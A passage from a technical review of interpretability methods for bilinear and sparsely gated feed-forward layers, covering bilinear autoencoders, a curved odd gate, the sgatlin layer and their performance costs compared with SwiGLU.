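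Part of the simplicity comes from the first two layers being nearly linear, with about 90% of their weight on interactions with the constant. This also made it possible to trace the final layer's eigenvectors back to the image and see recognisable digits. A language model's layers may not be so close to linear.

Like the eigenvector method, this method ignores the hidden units. It can validly rotate the directions between layers because no elementwise step acts on them in these networks.

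### Quadratic features for ordinary models

Bilinear layers can also help analyse models that don't contain any. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) develops an approach that also appears in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025). Each feature of a bilinear autoencoder is a quadratic form x·Wx of the input x, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder's features are directions. The bilinear autoencoder learns to reconstruct the products of all pairs of coordinates of x instead of x itself.

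They trained three versions on the residual stream of Qwen 3.5, a language model with 800 million parameters. In the simplest, each feature is one squared projection. In the second, each feature combines a few squared projections from a shared list, with only 0.1% of the possible combinations allowed. The third allows all combinations. The unrestricted version reconstructed best and the one with single projections worst in every layer they tested. In the second version, most features needed at most about five dimensions. One of these features is active on years and another on mentions of the United States, with separate clusters for the different tokens in "U.S.".

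Dooms and colleagues found that the individual features were not stable. Across autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty, 15% to 50% of the structure of individual features agreed, but the spaces spanned by all the features agreed by more than 90% if the penalties were similar. They conclude that which decomposition is true matters less than which is interpretable. The result doesn't carry over directly to the hidden units of a trained layer. Some disagreement is expected because the autoencoders had different penalties. They were also free to learn any dictionary, whereas usually only one set of units of the same size can compute a trained layer's function. But the result is a reason not to treat the terms of a learned quadratic dictionary as the model's own.

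### Can a curved gate keep the eigenvectors?

Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, looked for a gate that trains as well as Swish but leaves the eigenvectors interpretable. They tested the gate function (z − 0.01·sign(z))/(1 + 0.5|z|), which is odd, like MemGLU's. It is close to linear for small z and levels off below 2 for large z, so a gate projection of 4 becomes about 1.3.

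They trained image classifiers with this gate and computed eigenvectors from the weights, as for a bilinear layer. The eigenvectors looked like digits and items of clothing. Their cosine similarity with the eigenvectors of a true bilinear layer was 0.95 for the most important ones and never below 0.5.

But these eigenvectors no longer add up to the layer's output, because the gate is nonlinear. The paper shows that they resemble a bilinear layer's eigenvectors, but it doesn't show how much of the gated layer's output they reproduce. Abohwo and Mosen also examined eigenvectors only for images, so the resemblance may be weaker for language.

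We can apply the eigenvector method exactly to the even part of any SwiGLU or GeGLU layer without biases, since that part is half of a bilinear layer. The eigenvectors leave out the odd part, which contributes as much as the even part when a unit's gate is strongly open and cancels it when the gate is strongly closed.

### Making the gate sparse

*Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) instead keeps the multiplication linear and makes most units exactly zero. In its proposed layer, called sgatlin, each hidden unit has a score that is a linear function of the input. The units are divided into 16 groups, and only the eight highest-scoring units in each group contribute. Each of these adds its output vector p, multiplied by its score and by v·x. An active unit is therefore a bilinear unit whose score plays the role of g·x.

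To reduce computation, the layer compresses the input to 128 numbers and uses them to compute two short lists of scores for each group of units. Each unit's score is the sum of one entry from each list, so two lists of 112 entries give scores for 12,544 units. The largest layers have about 200,000 units, of which 128 are active on any token.

The selection makes the hidden units much more distinctive than those of a plain bilinear layer. It compares single units, which fixes the axes. Swapping a unit's score with its value projection, or negating both, would change which units are selected. We can still move scale and sign only between v and p, as in a SwiGLU layer. Each unit is also exactly zero most of the time, so we can ignore almost all units on a given token, far more than with a ReLU.

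Schug looked at which units were active on each token, and how strongly, in a four-layer model trained on children's stories, but didn't test whether single units mean anything. Tokens with similar patterns of active units tended to be similar in meaning. Names formed a cluster near a cluster of pronouns, and the patterns closest to the one for "dog" included those for other animals. Sometimes the nearest matches were the same word in other stories, so part of the structure reflects the current token rather than anything more abstract. Another part comes from the design, because units that share an entry in a score list tend to be active together.

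Schug also tested whether these sets store facts. In sentences such as "The turtle was slow", replacing the scores for one noun with those for a second noun shifted the model's prediction towards the second noun's adjective. The effect was moderate, and stronger at the noun than at the word just before the prediction. This suggests that groups of units have meaningful roles. Tests that researchers have used on SwiGLU neurons, such as describing and grading each unit, would show whether individual units also have such roles.

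### What the designs cost

If bilinear layers made models much worse, their interpretability would matter little in practice. The table gives losses for small language models trained on children's stories and accuracies for image classifiers trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothing.

| Design | Measure | Design's result | SwiGLU | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | loss, equal data | 1.337 | 1.321 | Pearce and colleagues |
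| Bilinear | loss, equal training time | 1.337 | 1.336 | Pearce and colleagues |
| Bilinear | loss, equal data | 1.907 | 1.904 | Abohwo and Mosen |
| Curved odd gate | loss, equal data | 1.902 | 1.904 | Abohwo and Mosen |
| Bilinear | accuracy | 84.6% | 86.8% | Abohwo and Mosen |
| Curved odd gate | accuracy | 86.2% | 86.8% | Abohwo and Mosen |

Bilinear layers are only slightly worse at language modelling. In the first comparison, SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less training. The curved gate does better than SwiGLU on stories, but the difference is too small to mean much. On clothing, the curved gate recovers most of the accuracy that the bilinear layer loses.

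*Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* tests larger models, with 500 million parameters, trained on web text. The test replaced both the attention layers' softmax function and the feed-forward layers. The modified model needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss, although the post estimates that the true difference could be anywhere from 15% worse to 10% better.

No published work compares the χ-nets of Dooms and colleagues with SwiGLU networks. The χ-nets were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate on house numbers than networks with ReLU layers. Bilinear autoencoders don't affect the model's performance, since they only analyse its activations, but they must be trained separately.

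Sgatlin is the only design here whose sparsity appears to improve performance. Schug trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with several kinds of feed-forward layer, including SwiGLU, and found that sgatlin gave lower perplexity across four fixed amounts of computation. Adding an activation function to v·x made sgatlin worse. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, perplexity rose from 18.2 to 20.6 with Swish, the best of the three functions tried. Fixing the number of arithmetic operations favours a layer that stores many parameters and uses few of them at a time. Sgatlin needs more memory for the same amount of computation, and current chips, which are built for dense calculations, may run it more slowly than a dense layer with the same number of operations.
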